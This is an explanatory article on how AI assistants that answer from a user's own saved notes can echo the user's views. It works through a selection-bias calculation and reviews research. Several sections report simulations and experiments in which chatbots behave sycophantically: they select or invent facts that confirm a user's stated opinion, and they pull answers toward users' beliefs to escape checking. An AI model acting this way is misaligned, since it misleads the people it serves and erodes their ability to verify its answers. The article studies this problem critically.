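# Agreement bias in AI assistants that answer from a user's own saved notes

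## What does it mean for an assistant to answer from saved notes?

Some AI assistants answer questions from a library of material their user has chosen to keep, such as clipped articles, highlighted passages, uploaded papers and handwritten notes. They usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Companies also use RAG with shared collections such as product manuals or legal archives. With a personal library, however, the person asking the questions also chose the material the answers can draw on. This can lead to agreement bias, in which the assistant's answers lean towards the user's existing view more than the wider evidence supports.

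### From a saved page to an answer

A teacher who collects articles on homework in primary schools might ask her assistant, "Does homework help young children learn?" The process starts well before the question, when she clips a page or uploads a PDF. The software stores the text and splits it into passages, often a few hundred words each, because a model can read only a limited amount at once and a long document covers too many subjects to match any single question well. Highlights are a special case because the reader has already selected the passages.

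An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates for meaning. Texts about similar things get nearby coordinates. When the teacher's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares the question's vector $q$ with the vector $p$ of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

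The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A passage reporting that evening assignments made no difference to eight-year-olds' test results can score high against the teacher's question even though the two share hardly any words. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study of what ChatGPT stores about its users, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose the same measure because it picks up paraphrase. The score does not depend on whether a passage is true.

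The software puts the few highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt with the question. The model writes its answer from that prompt, usually citing the passages. It has not been retrained on the teacher's reading. If the software includes only ten passages, the eleventh cannot affect the answer.

Products differ in how they select the saved text that the model sees. According to Google's *General Information*, a help page for its notebook product, the system retrieves first when the sources exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This suggests that a small collection can go to the model whole, so that the only selection is the user's choice of what to save. Readwise, a company whose apps store articles and highlights, offers outside assistants a hybrid search that combines matching by meaning with full-text search, as Homsi explained in *Reader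 Public Beta Update #14* (2026).

The "LLM wiki" is a bigger departure. R&D World reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, posted the idea in April 2026 as an alternative to fetching chunks of raw documents for every query. According to the summary in *Knowledge Compounding* (2026), a model compiles the raw material once into interlinked pages, which are then used to answer later questions. A wiki may not need vectors at all. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes a personal knowledge base of 709 pages, maintained by a language model, where a capable agent often ignored the index and opened pages directly by inferring their file paths. The model still reads only the pages it opens, not the whole collection.

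### How strictly products keep to the user's sources

Google's product is Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until 16 July 2026. More than 30 million people use it, Woodward wrote in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026). Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that chat responses "only use data from your sources", but the same help page lists experimental functions that include searching the web. Chats can also include web searches when the user opens the notebook in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*.

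Amazon sets a stricter limit for the Kindle Scribe, its tablet for reading and handwriting. In Amazon's *Ask Notebooks on Kindle Scribe*, answers use only information from the user's own notebooks, so this is close to a pure case of an assistant answering from saved notes.

Readwise's assistant searches everything the user has saved and cites each passage it uses. The tools in Readwise's *Global Ghostreader* can search, list and edit the library, but none can search the web. Readwise doesn't promise in the guide that the model will ignore what it learned in training, and such a promise would be hard to keep. Homsi warns, for example, that a related feature, which explains a term from the pages the reader has already reached, could give away the plot if the model already knows the book.

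Makers say that limiting an assistant to the user's sources improves accuracy. It probably does help prevent invented facts, since the user can check every citation, but it makes agreement bias worse. If nearly all of the teacher's saved articles argue against homework, an assistant that keeps strictly to them can't use the studies she never saved.

### What sits in a library

Libraries of saved notes mix outside sources, the user's own writing and earlier AI answers, which differ greatly in their value as evidence. A journal article about homework is evidence about homework, even if a teacher picked it from a large and divided literature. Her own note, "homework is mostly busywork", is evidence about what she thought when she wrote it, and perhaps about her classroom. An AI answer she saved last month reworks the material the model had at the time, and may add no new evidence.

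Users can easily add AI answers to their libraries, though the effort varies. Google's *Create & add notes in NotebookLM* describes two deliberate steps in Gemini Notebook, where the user saves a response as a note and then converts the note into a source. Later answers draw on the note only after it is converted, according to Monash University's *Using the notes feature for critical thinking*. Users can also add a chat with Gemini as a source, which takes less effort. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* lists these chats among the accepted source types.

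On the Kindle Scribe, one button pastes a response into the user's notebook, which the assistant also searches. According to Readwise's *Chat with your documents*, users can save a response to a document's note field, and it then syncs alongside their highlights. The LLM-wiki template in *Beyond Memory* (2026) makes it routine to file reusable answers as new pages.

An assistant that answers from saved notes can count one source several times. Suppose a teacher has saved an article reporting a study on homework, her own summary of the article, and an AI answer that drew on both. A search may return all three, and the assistant may cite them as separate support for a claim that rests on a single study. Unless the software labels each passage by origin, the overlap is hard for the model or the teacher to detect.

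### Libraries and memories

A memory system is software that extracts statements from past conversations, stores them and feeds them back to the model later. Like a library of saved notes, it puts personal text into the prompt. The two differ in who picks the text, and the best evidence on that comes from ChatGPT.

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their right under EU data-protection law to obtain their chat histories and then donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the user message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". They found such a request in 84 cases, about 4%. The system had created the other 96% without being asked.

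Keyword detection is crude, since it would class an entry as automatic if the user asked for it in unusual words. A larger audit suggests that this error is small. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and still classed 95.36% of the entries as automatic.

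Both audits describe ChatGPT's older design, in which the model wrote memory entries during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, says those entries depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, which does not fit well with what the audits counted. The same announcement introduced a more capable version of a background process that composes memories from many past chats without the user asking. Users can review and correct a summary of these memories. No published work appears to have repeated the audits on the new design, but its memories are even less like notes a user deliberately saves.

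Assistants also reword what users type when they save it as a memory. Most entries in the sample stayed close to the user's words. An AI judge rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, and two of the researchers checked a small sample of its ratings by hand. In one weak case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the stored memory was "User likes Nirvana." Similarly, a teacher who asks for arguments against homework to prepare for a debate could end up with a memory that she opposes it. An article in her library, by contrast, still contains its author's words.

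Few of these memories record opinions. By the researchers' count, about half the entries held some psychological information, mostly about desires and preferences. Beliefs, a category that included values and self-image, appeared in 11% of the psychological entries, or roughly 6% of all entries.

Library and memory are becoming harder to tell apart in products. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when someone adds chats to a notebook in the Gemini app, Google will consider all of them when responding, unless the user turns off a setting called "notebook memory". An LLM wiki also falls between the two, because the user chooses the source material but a model writes the pages about it.

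### Agreement bias and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is one possible cause of agreement bias, which describes the answers themselves, whatever produced them. Discussions of personalised AI often treat the two as the same thing. *When Your AI Knows You Too Well*, a September 2026 article by Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou on the academic-publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, describes assistants that tailor responses to what the user seems to want to hear, and calls this sycophancy. But some of the failures it lists can happen without such tailoring. For example, an agent can phrase its searches in the user's terms and miss literature that uses unfamiliar terminology, and a search engine with no tendency to please the user would do the same.

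In principle, an experimenter could separate the causes by changing one at a time. The experimenter could first keep the teacher's stated opinion fixed and replace her library with one that favours homework. If the answer changes, the library was shaping it. The experimenter could then restore her original library and have her say that she now supports homework. If the answer changes this time, the model is responding to her opinion, and if it sacrifices accuracy to do so, that is sycophancy. Both effects could appear in the same assistant.

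Neither swap would show that the original answer was biased. If the best research finds that homework does little for young children, an assistant that tells the teacher so is right, even though it agrees with her. Agreement bias exists only relative to the wider evidence, so measuring it requires comparing the assistant's answers with evidence from outside the library.

### Questions about the notes and questions about the world

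Sometimes an assistant should simply report the user's view. If the teacher asks, "What did I conclude about homework?", the right answer is whatever her notes say, even if they are one-sided or mistaken. Softening her conclusion with outside research would make the answer wrong. But if she asks, "Is homework useless?", she is asking about the world, and her notes are only a sample of the evidence that she chose herself.

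Readwise's suggestions include both sorts of question. Homsi proposes asking "What have I read about [topic]" or what a given author argues across the essays the user has saved, and the user's library can settle either one. A Readwise guide to chatting with highlights starts with a similar example, a half-remembered quotation about rejecting social media. It then suggests asking what mistakes new non-fiction writers commonly make, how a product manager should balance two groups of users, and "How can I find my purpose in life?" According to the guide, the assistant will answer these by synthesising the user's "entire reading history". That may be just what someone asking about purpose wants, since their favourite passages are a reasonable place to look. But the answer to the question about common mistakes doesn't depend on who is asking, and an answer drawn from highlights of three like-minded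 writing coaches could be wrong.

Users type questions about their notes and questions about the world into the same box, and the assistant can process both in the same way. Faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved documents support the statements in an answer, is nearly a full test of quality when the question is about the notes. It is only a partial test for a question about the world, because an answer can match its sources perfectly and still mislead if the sources are one-sided. Gemini Notebook has one safeguard, which is that it will not answer when the sources lack the information. This doesn't help a user who has saved ten articles on one side of a dispute, because those articles do contain an answer.

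In a comment on Staiman and Zhou's article in The Scholarly Kitchen, a reader named Ilya described a way around the problem of memory. He pointed out that a memory is an automatically generated document in which the AI chooses or interprets what to keep. For research, he had therefore switched almost entirely to agents in Obsidian, a note-taking app, where the AI can see his notes but cannot form memories of its own. He wrote that this gives "extremely personalised replies but no AI-generated and accumulated bias." Another commenter asked what the downsides were but got no reply.

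Ilya's arrangement removes one source of distortion, provided that AI answers stay out of the notes. But he still chooses what to save, and those choices now determine the personal material behind every reply. No published experiment seems to have tested, on real personal note collections, whether this is enough to make an assistant agree with its user more than the evidence warrants, even if the model itself has no bias toward agreement. The 709-page wiki is real, but the study of it examined how an agent navigates the pages. For now, the answer has to come largely by analogy from research on how people choose what to read and how models handle the documents they receive.

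## Can an assistant with no wish to please still agree too much?

Yes. If the saved documents are one-sided, the answer can be one-sided too, without any flattery from the model. Suppose the teacher who collects articles on homework believes that it does little for young children's learning. Her assistant can read her library accurately, reason correctly and make no attempt to please her, and still favour her view far more than the research does.

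### Ten findings for and five against

Researchers have published 100 findings on the teacher's claim, 50 for it and 50 against. She saves each supporting finding with probability 0.2 and each opposing one with probability 0.1, a ratio close to what experiments on selective exposure have found. On average, her library holds 10 findings for the claim and 5 against.

Suppose also that a finding comes out in support two-thirds of the time if the claim is true and one-third of the time if it is false. Each supporting finding then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each opposing finding halves them. Someone who started at even odds and read all 100 findings would end at even odds, because the 50 doublings and 50 halvings cancel. Someone who read only the library and took it at face value would get

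$$2^{10}\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{5}=32$$

or odds of 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Every finding in the library is real, and the calculation would be correct for 15 findings that nobody had selected.

To allow for the teacher's habit, we need to know how often a *saved* finding supports the claim. If the claim is true, the share is

$$\frac{\tfrac23\times0.2}{\tfrac23\times0.2+\tfrac13\times0.1}=0.8$$

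and if the claim is false, the same calculation gives 0.5. A saved supporting finding therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 instead of 2. A saved opposing finding multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.5, so it counts for more than before, because she tends to skip findings like it. The corrected odds are

$$1.6^{10}\times0.4^{5}\approx1.13$$

or about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%. The reason is that, with her habit, 15 saved findings would include about 12 supporting ones if the claim were true and 7 or 8 if it were false. Ten is almost exactly in between.

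The error grows as the user saves more findings. With 20 findings for and 10 against, the face-value odds rise to 1,024 to 1, while the corrected odds stay below 1.3 to 1.

The example treats all findings as independent and equally strong, but real findings are not. A real assistant also doesn't calculate odds. It would write something like "most of your sources find little benefit from homework", which is true of the library but would leave the teacher thinking that the research supports her view when it is evenly split.

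This is selection neglect, or treating a selected sample as if it were representative, and human readers do it too. It differs from sycophancy, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines for factual questions as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. The teacher's assistant moves exactly as far as 15 unselected findings would justify, but it wrongly treats the findings as unselected.

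### Why the assistant can't correct for the habit

The correction used the teacher's saving rates, which the assistant doesn't know. What it can see is the ratio of supporting to opposing findings in the library, and that ratio is a product of two others:

$$\frac{\text{for, in library}}{\text{against, in library}}=\frac{\text{for, in the research}}{\text{against, in the research}}\times\frac{\text{saving rate, for}}{\text{saving rate, against}}$$

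A library that favors one view two to one could come from evenly split research and a user who saves that side twice as often, or from research that favors the view two to one and a user who saves both sides at the same rate. It could even belong to someone who deliberately saves criticism of her own view. The odds in the table assume that the reader knows the user's saving habit and starts from even odds.

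| Findings in the research | Share saved | Library | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for, 50 against | 20% of those for, 10% of those against | 10 for, 5 against | about 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 for, 50 against | 10% of each | 10 for, 5 against | 32 to 1 |
| 80 for, 20 against | 12.5% of those for, 25% of those against | 10 for, 5 against | about 900 to 1 |

The three libraries could be identical word for word. An assistant that always applied the correction from the first row would be badly wrong about the other two users.

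A more capable model would have the same problem. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that when an outcome affects which cases enter a sample, no method can recover the true proportions from the sample alone without further assumptions, however large the sample. Their proof uses two situations that produce the same data. In the first, the true proportion is one-half and the two outcomes enter the sample with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the second, the outcome doesn't affect selection and the true proportion is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With saving rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the second proportion is two-thirds, the same as 10 findings out of 15.

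Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, describe the same weakness in psychological terms. People with "metacognitive myopia" use the information in front of them accurately but almost entirely overlook how it reached them. They argue that language models behave this way, and that a model can give a biased answer precisely because it has captured its sample well. They suggest having the model check for such risks in a hidden line of reasoning before it replies. The proposal is theoretical, and some of the symptoms they list still lack much empirical support. If the check worked, the assistant might warn the teacher that her library could be lopsided, but it still couldn't tell her by how much.

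Her own notes wouldn't show whether she saved selectively either. A strong opinion in them might make selective saving more likely, but she might hold that opinion because the research favors it two to one.

To tell the cases apart, the assistant needs outside information about one of the two ratios. A log of what she opened but didn't save would show her saving rates, though only for material that reached her. If a colleague with the same views sends her most of her reading, the log wouldn't show how the colleague chose it. To estimate the other ratio, the assistant could run a search she had no part in, or find a systematic review, which gathers studies by rules fixed in advance. What the model learned about the research in training is also outside information, but products that restrict answers to the user's sources discourage the model from using it.

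Bareinboim and colleagues also show that partial information can be enough. Suppose the teacher pays no attention to a finding's conclusion, and her library leans only because of where she reads. A teaching magazine published 40 of the 100 findings, 30 for her claim and 10 against, and she saves 30% of them. A research digest published the other 60, with 20 for and 40 against, and she saves 5%. Her library again holds 10 for and 5 against, with nine and three from the magazine and one and two from the digest. In the library, three-quarters of the magazine's findings support the claim, as do a third of the digest's. Weighting these shares by how much each outlet really published gives

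$$0.4\times\tfrac34+0.6\times\tfrac13=0.5$$

which is the true proportion. The assistant would need only the two outlets' publication counts from outside. In practice, three saved items from the digest are a thin basis for an estimate, and the method fails if she also picks by conclusion within each outlet.

### Confidence without progress

Two papers from February 2026 examine what happens to a person whose evidence is selected to match her beliefs. Both are about chatbots, so they apply to saved notes only by analogy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. In its model, a user who has seen some data $d_0$ gives each of several hypotheses a probability $p(h\mid d_0)$. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, at random according to these probabilities, names it, and asks a chatbot for more evidence.

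An impartial chatbot ignores $h^*$ and returns an example from the real world. Over many rounds, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead returns an example $d_1$ drawn from $p(d\mid h^*)$, which is what the world would produce if she were right. She takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Her new belief in any hypothesis $h$, averaged over everything she might have named and every example she might have received, is

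$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The last sum on the left equals the denominator, so the two cancel, and the remaining terms sum to her initial belief. The true state of the world does not appear in the expression, so her belief cannot move towards it on average.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Suppose users start at even odds between two rival claims, and the examples favour the named claim two times in three. After one exchange, half the users believe the first claim with probability 2/3 and the other half with probability 1/3. The average is still one-half, but no user is undecided any more. After repeated exchanges, users become nearly certain of one claim or the other.

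The result depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their belief. If a user gives one claim a probability of 2/3 and always names that claim, the selection would push her further towards it, to 70% on average after one more exchange.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. An AI agent then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both rules.

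When the agent took random sequences of even numbers from a list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its default state. The rate was 8.4% when the researchers told the agent to confirm each guess and 14.1% when they told it to contradict them, though the difference between these two could be chance. Participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default model and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their guess was probably wrong.

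The task is abstract and has low stakes. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Still, the gap in discovery between random sequences and the default model is large.

In a fifth condition, the researchers told the model to validate participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences. In this condition, 11.8% of participants found the rule, about twice the default model's rate. The paper reports no test of that difference, so it may be noise. Still, there is no sign in this result that praise held people back, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

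It is unclear why the default model chose unhelpful examples. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded agreement. They also suggest that the model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, or may favour text consistent with what came before, neither of which requires a wish to please.

### A chatbot that selects only true facts

The second paper is closer to the case of saved notes. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. They simulated a perfectly rational user who starts at 50% confidence in a claim. In each round, she states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately receives two facts, each with a 60% chance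 of pointing towards the truth, and reports one of them. She then updates her belief as if the chatbot had picked the fact at random.

An impartial chatbot picks a fact to report at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, $\pi$, from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic.

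The researchers then prevented the chatbot from inventing facts. This "factual sycophant" can only choose which of the two real facts to report, and they compare it to a chatbot that uses RAG and cites its sources but whose makers still train it for user approval. Users went wrong less often, but the rate still rose with $\pi$ and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at $\pi=0.1$.

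Selection has a large effect here. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A factual sycophant does so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the opinion, which is 64% of the time. The user therefore sees mostly evidence for a false opinion, even though every fact reported is true. With ten facts to choose from, the figure would be over 99%.

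Warning the user helps, but it doesn't fully protect her. Chandra and colleagues' "informed" user knows how the chatbot selects what to say, but not how often it does so ($\pi$). She estimates both $\pi$ and the truth of the claim during the conversation, and goes wrong much less often than the naive user. Against a chatbot that invents facts, she does worst at low and middling values of $\pi$, because beyond about 0.6 the flattery is so constant that she notices and stops listening. Against the factual sycophant, her error rate stays above the baseline at every $\pi$ from 0.2 up. She is more vulnerable to this chatbot than to the one that invents facts, and the researchers suspect this is because selected truths are harder to detect statistically. They compare her vulnerability to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what to investigate,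 even when the judge knows the strategy.

These are simulations with one yes-or-no claim and an idealised user. The researchers chose the settings arbitrarily but say the overall patterns don't depend strongly on them.

### What carries over to saved notes

In both papers, the selection follows what the user has just said. The teacher's library is different because she chose its contents before asking her question, and they stay the same if she changes her mind. If she began to support homework last month, her assistant would now argue against her, using articles she saved when she opposed it. A library is biased towards the views its owner held while building it, and she usually still holds them.

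The runaway growth in confidence doesn't carry over directly either. Each round in the two papers brings new evidence, but if the teacher asks her library the same question ten times, she gets the same 15 findings. A careful reader who reached 32 to 1 the first time would stay there. The teacher's confidence would grow further only if she saved more one-sided material between questions or counted the same findings twice.

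Batista and Griffiths' result that users make no progress also depends on where the examples come from. Their sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, whereas the teacher's library comes from real research, filtered by her habit. If the research contained 20 findings for her view and 80 against, and she saved a fifth of the supporting findings and a tenth of the opposing ones, her library would hold 4 for and 8 against. The assistant would tell her she was wrong, but would understate how strongly the evidence was against her. This two-to-one habit can make the library favor her view only if the research leans against her by less than two to one, so the library is more likely to mislead her about which side has more support when the question is closely contested.

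The central point about the factual sycophant still holds, because it depends on which truths reach the reader, not on when someone chose them. Batista and Griffiths' observation also holds that a reader who interprets evidence without bias can still be misled by assuming that nobody selected it. With a library, the assistant may make that assumption even if the teacher knows the evidence was selected.

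The lesson of the informed user applies here too, with some differences. Suppose the teacher suspects herself of selective saving and thinks it equally likely that she saves evenly or favours her own side two to one. She should then conclude from her 10 and 5 that the odds are about 3.2 to 1. That is far better than 32 to 1, but it still favours her claim more than evenly split research does. The simulated user had 100 rounds in which to notice that replies tracked her opinions, while the teacher has only one library to learn from. But the teacher can go back and look at what she didn't save.

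### What checking the answers can achieve

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that the way users check an assistant's answers can encourage it to agree with them. In their mathematical model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised, and it gains nothing from agreement itself. A more reliable AI gives its own evidence more weight, so its answers differ more from what the user expected. To make a weaker AI look reliable, the company therefore has it exaggerate that difference, even if the user checks every answer equally often.

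The result changes if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checks hurt the weaker model because its answers tend to be further from the truth. Its best policy is then to pull at least some answers towards what the user already believed, since users check those answers less often. This would be another way for agreement to arise without a reward for agreeing, though the company would still be shaping answers around the user's reactions. In the teacher's library, agreement can arise without any such strategy. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't show that companies behave this way.

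In this model, a check reveals the truth about the question. The teacher would not learn that truth by opening a passage her assistant cites, and all ten of her supporting findings would pass if she checked them that way.

### Whether a one-sided answer changes minds

An answer can agree with a user without pushing her further towards her view. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

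The ordinary chatbot was about as one-sided as the teacher's library, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the participant's initial view. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The researchers surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had expected the opposite. The slant did have an effect, since with the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the participant's initial view and the convergence almost disappeared.

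Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot and corrected for the slant they expected. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave more facts and more opposing arguments, and also among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have had more practice at discounting flattery.

This is good evidence that a two-to-one answer doesn't always entrench its reader. It is less reassuring about saved notes, where both explanations are weaker. The chatbot could draw on everything it had learned in training, while an assistant that keeps to the teacher's library mostly returns things she has already read. Someone who discounts a chatbot's compliments may also not think to discount accurate quotations from published articles, especially ones she picked herself.

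## Do people save what they already agree with?

People probably do save what they already agree with, to some extent, though no one seems to have measured it. The teacher in the homework example saved findings for her view twice as often as findings against it. That ratio comes from experiments on selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's beliefs, but those experiments tested what people chose to read rather than what they saved. Researchers who study how people keep bookmarks and clippings have mostly asked other questions.

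### Choosing from a balanced list

The main evidence is *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in all. In a typical study, participants state an opinion, make a decision or report a habit such as smoking. The researchers then offer them articles on the same subject, usually as a list of titles or summaries, with half supporting their position and half opposing it. In a 1961 experiment, for example, mothers said whether they thought child development depended mainly on genes or on environment, then chose which side's speech to hear. They overwhelmingly chose the side they already favoured.

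The average preference for agreeing information was d = 0.36, where d measures a difference in standard deviations. A standard conversion turns this into an odds ratio:

$$e^{1.81\times0.36}\approx1.92$$

The odds of choosing an agreeing item were therefore almost twice the odds of choosing an opposing one. Given one article from each side, people would choose the agreeing one about 66% of the time. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, put this more hopefully to the University of Illinois News Bureau, saying that people will seek out the other side close to one time in three.

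With an odds ratio of 1.92, the mix of articles someone ends up with depends on how selective she is. If she takes half of what she is offered, she would take about 58% of the agreeing items and 42% of the opposing ones, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. If she takes one item in twenty, the ratio is close to 1.9 to 1. People presumably save a small share of what they come across, so two to one is a reasonable estimate for a library, if the preference carries over to saving at all.

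The average hides large differences between situations. The table uses the same conversion to turn some of Hart and colleagues' results into ratios.

| Situation | d | Odds of choosing agreeing over opposing items |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Political issues | 0.46 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Business and organisations | 0.20 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Issues connected to lasting values | 0.51 | 2.5 to 1 |
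| Other issues | 0.24 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Agreeing articles from non-experts | 0.00 | 1 to 1 |
| Agreeing items more useful for the task | 0.54 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Opposing items more useful for the task | −0.39 | 1 to 2 |

Values seem to explain much of the difference between topics. Once the researchers controlled for how closely an issue touched people's values and several other factors, topic no longer made a significant difference. They counted child-rearing as a values question, so homework probably belongs in the 2.5-to-1 row.

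### When people look at the other side

Hart and colleagues expected people who wanted to be right to choose more evenly. This was true when the opposing material helped with a task. Participants who expected to debate, for instance, needed to know the other side's arguments, and in such cases the preference reversed. Only 11 of the 300 groups of participants were in this position, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

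Higher stakes didn't have the same effect. The preference was 0.39 when the issue could affect participants' own lives and 0.35 when it couldn't. People avoided opposing articles more when the source was an expert than when it was an amateur, which makes sense if they were trying to protect a belief, since a weak argument doesn't threaten it. Confident people were more willing to look at opposing articles, with a preference of 0.23 compared with 0.45 among the least confident.

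People's preference for supporting information may also depend on whether they have already made a decision. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, studied people using user reviews to choose products such as a camera or a hotel. Participants indicated their leaning by moving an unmarked slider, which was intended to keep them from feeling they had already decided. They showed no preference for reviews that supported their leaning until after they had made the decision. Other experiments have found this preference before the decision too, especially when researchers asked participants for a preliminary choice.

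By this account, someone's library could be fairly balanced while she is still working out what to think, but would start to favor her view if she kept adding to it after she had decided. The articles the teacher saved in her training year might be more balanced than those she saved after she stopped setting homework.

Chaxel and colleagues also found that people interpreted reviews in favour of the option they preferred, both before and after choosing. This could affect highlights and notes more than saved articles. Even if the teacher saves a balanced article, she might highlight only the paragraph that supports her view, or write a summary more one-sided than the original.

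### Whether the figure has held

No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced this one. The true preference may be smaller than it found, for reasons that apply to psychology meta-analyses in general. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics that each had both a meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* estimates that correcting for the tendency to publish positive results lowers the median effect in psychology from 0.37 to 0.26.

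Neither work reanalyses Hart and colleagues' data. The ratio would be 1.6 to 1 if their figure shrank to 0.26, and about 1.2 to 1 if it shrank to a third of its size.

Publication bias may have affected research on selective exposure less than research on other topics. Hart and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies and found none. Dissertations and theses, which don't depend on journal editors, showed a much larger preference than journal articles did (1.00 compared with 0.35), although only seven groups came from them. The researchers suggest that editors were willing to publish null results because the subject was controversial.

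Attempts to repeat individual experiments have had mixed results. One study in the meta-analysis found that people preferred information that agreed with their views when they had ten items to choose from, but not when they had two. This matters for saved notes because readers choose from far more than two articles. FORRT's *Selective exposure and information quantity*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one failed and one successful attempt to repeat the study.

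Another weakness is that about 96% of the groups consisted of university or high-school students. The few others showed a larger preference, at 0.66, so the average could be too low for working adults. The limited choice of material could also make the average too high. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, an experiment with texts about migration, warns that people may look more selective when they can choose only between supporting and opposing material. Outside a laboratory, they can ignore the subject and read about something else.

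The direction of the preference is therefore better established than its size.

### Surroundings and choice

An older objection is that people mostly see agreeable information because of where they live and work, whether or not they prefer it. Freedman and Sears argued this in a 1965 review of 14 research reports. They found that experiments offering a free choice of information contradicted this preference about as often as they supported it. Exposure in everyday life was clearly one-sided, but they attributed this to the information available to people. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* summarises the argument, listing education, social connections and occupation among the causes. On this view, a teacher at a school that has abolished homework will see a lot of articles against homework because her colleagues send them to her.

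Hart and colleagues' larger collection of experiments partly answers the objection by showing an average preference even when the list is balanced. It can't show how much everyday one-sidedness comes from that preference, since a balanced list removes the effect of surroundings. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a German study about refugees, found that political ideology predicted selective exposure while none of the media it examined did, which its researchers found very hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on supply. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) treats segregation and people's own selectivity as working together, which seems the most sensible reading.

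For a library, either cause is enough. The share of published findings that end up in the teacher's library depends on how many reach her and how many of those she keeps:

$$\frac{\text{share saved, for}}{\text{share saved, against}}=\frac{\text{share reaching her, for}}{\text{share reaching her, against}}\times\frac{\text{share of those kept, for}}{\text{share of those kept, against}}$$

Suppose 60% of the supporting findings reach her but only 30% of the opposing ones, and she saves a third of everything she sees. She then saves 20% of the supporting findings and 10% of the opposing ones, as in the earlier example, even though she has no preference for agreement. If she is also twice as likely to save a supporting finding she sees as an opposing one, supporting findings will outnumber opposing ones four to one in her library.

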